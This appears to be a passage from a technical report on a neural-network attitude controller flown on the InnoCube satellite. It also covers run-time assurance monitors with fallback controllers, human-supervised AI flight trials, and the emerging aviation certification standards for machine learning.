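InnoCube has no star tracker to measure its true direction, so its computer calculates these angles solely by adding up the turn rates measured by the gyroscopes. A constant gyroscope error makes this sum drift, and the controller follows the drift because it acts on the same sum. An unnoticed error of 0.01° per second would turn the satellite by almost 3° in 276 seconds while the recorded error stayed close to zero. Djebko and colleagues call their figures conservative because the readings contain sensor errors, which is reasonable for random noise but not for a constant bias. The figures show how well the network held the angle it was given, which was the aim of the trial, but they don't show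 where the satellite actually pointed.

After this flight, Djebko and colleagues trained the network further, with new safety limits in the simulator, and flew it in December. On 15 December it made six turns from different directions. On 17 December it made seven manoeuvres in a row, the last six of them the same 120° turn. InnoCube's own controller, a PD controller (a PID controller without the running total), also flew both sets of manoeuvres. A manoeuvre counted as settled once all three axes had stayed within 1° for 15 seconds.

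| | Network, in orbit | Network, simulated | PD controller, in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled, list of seven | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Time to settle, repeated turn | 44–96 s | 36–38 s | 66–74 s (three turns) |
| Settled, list of six | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The PD controller settled in every manoeuvre only when Djebko and colleagues relaxed the limit to 1.8° for the first list and 2° for the second. They present the comparison as a reference rather than a contest, which is reasonable because the strictest accuracy requirement of InnoCube's original mission was 17°, so nobody had tuned the controller for precision.

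The PD controller's errors were largest in roll, perhaps because its roll gain was too low. Its designers set that gain to about a fifth of the gain on the other axes because the satellite turns most easily about its long axis. With the satellite at rest, a roll error below about 2° therefore produces a command of less than 0.000015 newton metres, the minimum wheel torque in the simulator. If the real wheels have a similar minimum, they would not respond to such a command. A higher roll gain might have closed much of the gap between the two controllers. The network's more aggressive commands avoid this problem but make the wheels work harder.

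### What the training ranges left out

Measurements in orbit helped Djebko and colleagues to refine the moments of inertia, which turned out to differ from the design estimates by at most 2.5%. The 15% range had therefore prepared the network for an error that was hardly there. The larger differences were elsewhere:

- Below about 350 revolutions per minute (rpm), the wheel-speed estimates were unreliable. A reading could jump by more than 150 rpm while the wheel itself turned steadily, and near zero a wheel could ignore commands for several seconds.
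- After power-on, each wheel stayed dead for a random time of up to about 20 seconds.
- The satellite was a much stronger magnet than expected, so the Earth's magnetic field kept twisting it. On one axis its magnetic moment was 0.46 A·m², and the coils meant to cancel it could manage only about 0.35. A second set of coils would have made up the difference, but the operators judged it unsafe to run both control computers at once.
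- Shortly after launch, the operators tightened the safety limits. On the first manoeuvre, the wheels could change speed by only 50 rpm per second, compared with 336 in that network's training. Their top speed was 1,000 rpm on two axes and 500 on the third, compared with 16,400.

The team knew about the unreliable speed range before launch. They had trained a second network to use the coils to keep the wheels out of that range, but this takes more than 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes). The first tests could run only while the satellite was in contact with the ground station, for 12 minutes at most, so the second network stayed switched off.

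The controller still worked despite these surprises, but they probably explain much of the variation in how long the same turn took in orbit, which ranged from 44 to 96 seconds. On 8 December, a wheel twice failed to respond to commands for several seconds and then jumped, and the manoeuvre took 132 seconds to settle. The leftover magnetism had little effect in such short runs because the wheels can produce hundreds of times as much torque as it does.

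A range chosen in advance covers only the errors engineers anticipated, so a wider inertia range would not have prepared the network for a wheel that takes 20 seconds to start moving. Djebko and colleagues deliberately left the wheel model uncorrected to test whether the network could handle conditions absent from its training, and it did. But a satellite also tolerates delay well because it keeps turning at roughly the same rate without commands, whereas 20 seconds without control multiplies any error in the plant dx/dt = x + u by nearly 500 million.

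The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) concludes from the first tests that AI "can be reliably applied in safety-critical space missions". The evidence is too weak to support this claim. Even if the 13 manoeuvres on the two December lists had been independent random tests, success in all of them would rule out only failure rates above about 21%.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

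Djebko and colleagues added a *Safety Cage* so that they did not have to rely on the network to keep the satellite safe. The design comes from a European handbook on machine learning in space and consists of fixed limits and a monitor that enforces them. The main danger was a fast spin, which could strain the antennas and disrupt communication and power.

Conservation of angular momentum provides part of this protection. If the satellite and its wheels start at rest, a wheel at its later limit of 1,500 rpm can turn the body at no more than about 12° per second, whatever the network commands. But about the long axis, where the body is easiest to turn, a wheel at its limit of 700 rpm could produce about 24° per second. The monitor covers this case by switching off the network if the satellite turns faster than 20° per second on any axis.

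After a switch-off, the satellite goes into an idle state with no commands, and a person has to reset it before the next experiment. Idling is safe because InnoCube has solar panels on all four long sides and collects enough power even while tumbling. The limit on wheel speed also helps keep this state safe. When the wheels lose power, their momentum passes into the body, so wheels that were turning too fast could cause the spin that the monitor is meant to prevent.

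The network never crossed a limit in orbit, so the flights did not test the switch.

#### The general design

Engineers call this arrangement *run-time assurance*, or a *Simplex architecture*. It combines a controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple *fallback controller* that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor lets the unproven controller act only while the fallback could still recover from anything the unproven controller might do before the next check.

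The one-line plant shows how to choose the switching point. Suppose the motor can deliver commands between −1 and 1, and the fallback is the clipped rule u = −clip(2x, −1, 1), which recovers from any x between −1 and 1. The monitor checks x every T seconds. In the worst case, the network pushes outward at full strength from one check to the next, and x grows to (x + 1)·e^T − 1. This must stay below 1, so the monitor has to switch unless

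x < 2e^(−T) − 1

and likewise for negative x. With a check every tenth of a second, the limit is just over 0.80. From 0.80, the worst possible network can push x to 0.99 before the fallback takes over and brings it back.

This proof uses the plant equation, the motor's limits and the fallback, but no property of the network. It would hold for a network with billions of weights, or if random commands replaced the network's output. Engineers can therefore replace or retrain the network without redoing the proof.

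The guarantee is only that the state stays within the limits. The network with the spike from the first section can leave x stuck at 0.51 without the monitor ever intervening. Donti and colleagues' correction layer adjusts each command the network issues so that the state approaches the target, but it restricts the network everywhere, not just near the limits.

#### What the guarantee rests on

The switching point must allow for every error that could make the monitor wrong or delay the fallback. The table gives the largest safe switching point for the one-line plant, rounded down, when the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds.

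| Conditions | Switch when the reading exceeds |
|---|---|
| No errors | 0.80 |
| Sensor wrong by up to 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Switching takes 0.3 s | 0.34 |
| True plant is dx/dt = ax + u, a from 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.48 |
| All three | no value is safe |

The first assumption is that the sensors are correct. InnoCube's monitor reads the same telemetry as the network, so a gyroscope that reads too low could hide a spin from both. False readings can also cause needless switching, since a 150 rpm jump in a wheel-speed reading is a large part of a 700 rpm limit. A second, independent sensor for the monitor helps with both problems.

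The monitor must also switch early enough. If the checking interval and the switching delay total more than 0.69 seconds, the worst network can drive x from zero past 1 before the fallback acts, so no switching point is safe. A lower switching point gives more protection but takes control away from the network more often, including in many situations it would have handled well.

The third assumption is that the fallback can recover the plant. InnoCube can stop issuing commands, but an unstable plant would then fail, so its fallback has to be a working controller with a known region of attraction. A linear controller with a Lyapunov proof is a natural choice. For a plant with many state variables, though, the region that engineers can prove is often much smaller than the true one, and the monitor then confines the network to that smaller region.

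The last row of the table shows that a controller with a monitor still needs an uncertainty set. Engineers no longer have to prove anything about the network, but they still have to know how wrong the plant model, the sensors and the timing can be. InnoCube's 20-second dead time would also have affected any fallback that needed freshly started wheels.

### Trials with a pilot on board

A person can act as the monitor, with manual control as the fallback. DARPA (2026), a US defence research agency, announced in July that an AI agent was controlling a modified F-16 in flight tests. A pilot in the cockpit monitors the agent and can take back control with a switch. The modification leaves the aircraft's core software unchanged. DARPA does not describe how the agent learned to fly, so the flights are an example of human supervision, but not necessarily of reinforcement learning.

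The aircraft trials are expanding in stages. Earlier flights used a single research aircraft, the X-62A, while the 2026 flights use converted aircraft from the ordinary fleet. Later flights are to test several agents and then several aircraft together. InnoCube's operators also worked in stages, first controlling the experiments live and later letting the satellite run lists of commands unattended for up to 15 minutes. They raised the limit on changes in wheel speed from 50 rpm per second in the first flight to 100 rpm per second in later ones.

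A human monitor has to meet the same conditions as an automatic one. On the one-line plant, where the limit is 0.69 seconds, a pilot who needed a second to notice a problem and react would be too late. A pilot can supervise an aircraft at a safe height, where most mistakes leave several seconds for recovery, but a fast inner loop needs an automatic monitor. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The person also needs training, warnings, and a workable way to override the system and recover.

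### Margins and certification

Conventional flight controllers are customarily required to have a gain margin of 6 decibels and a phase margin of 45°. Six decibels is about a factor of two, so the loop must stay stable if its gain doubles or halves. The rule u = −2x on the one-line plant has a phase margin of 60° and tolerates any gain factor above 0.5. It meets both requirements, but it barely meets the one for gain, since −6 decibels is a factor of 0.501.

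The clipped network also passes, because it is the same rule near zero. But a weak motor shrinks the range of starting states from which it recovers, so an engineer who applies this requirement to a network should also specify the range of states from which the loop must recover under the same changes.

Engineers can check a network's margins by linearising it at each flight condition, or by increasing a delay in simulation, as Stepanyan and colleagues proposed for adaptive controllers. For the second method, they have to convert the 45° phase margin into a time delay, using the crossover frequency of a comparable linear design.

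#### The unfinished standard

Certification also depends on how engineers developed the software. In conventional avionics, they trace each piece of code to a requirement, and a reviewer can read the code to judge whether it meets that requirement. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, explains that this does not work for machine learning because people cannot directly understand a complex trained model, and the model's details do not trace back to the system's requirements.

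SAE and EUROCAE have worked together on AI since 2019 and are writing a joint standard for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the two bodies planned to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The first issue will not cover reinforcement learning. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, it is limited to models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards. Freezing a policy meets the requirement that it not change, but the policy still did not learn from labelled examples. It generated its own training data in a simulator, so a reviewer would have to examine the simulator and the reward instead of a fixed dataset. The second issue is to cover reinforcement learning, and EUROCAE plans to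 publish, by 30 June 2027, a separate analysis of what the first issue lacks for this purpose.

The first issue also excludes the most critical functions. Aviation grades functions from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety, and the draft covers nothing above level C. A network that alone keeps an airliner stable would be at level A, so the draft would exclude it however it was trained. A monitor and a fallback might lower the level required of the network, if engineers can show that these contain its failures.

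Some neural controllers might fit the first issue. A network trained to imitate a conventional controller learns from labelled examples, because the conventional controller supplies the correct command for each state. Engineers could also use reinforcement learning to find a good policy and then train a second network to copy it. The second network would learn from labelled examples too, but this would probably not satisfy a regulator, because nobody would have shown that the labels are right.

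#### European and American guidance

In Europe, EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in aviation on 10 November 2025. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and reinforcement learning will follow later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. They apply to systems that assist people or work with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

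The agency's guidance on AI is further along than its rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper, open for consultation until 12 August, which adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, including operations with no person present. The concept paper describes the kind of evidence the agency may expect from applicants, but it is not a binding regulation.

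The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also states, on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". In its roadmap, quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the agency recommends gaining experience with experimental aircraft first, since scheduled passenger flights require the highest level of safety. It also warns that systems that keep learning in service may need continuous monitoring or repeated certification. A policy with frozen weights avoids that difficulty. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine-learning systems with confidence.

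Researchers have begun to propose assurance methods specifically for reinforcement learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, a method for machine learning, to build an *assurance argument*, a structured case that links each safety claim to its evidence. Its example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding, a much simpler case than an aircraft.
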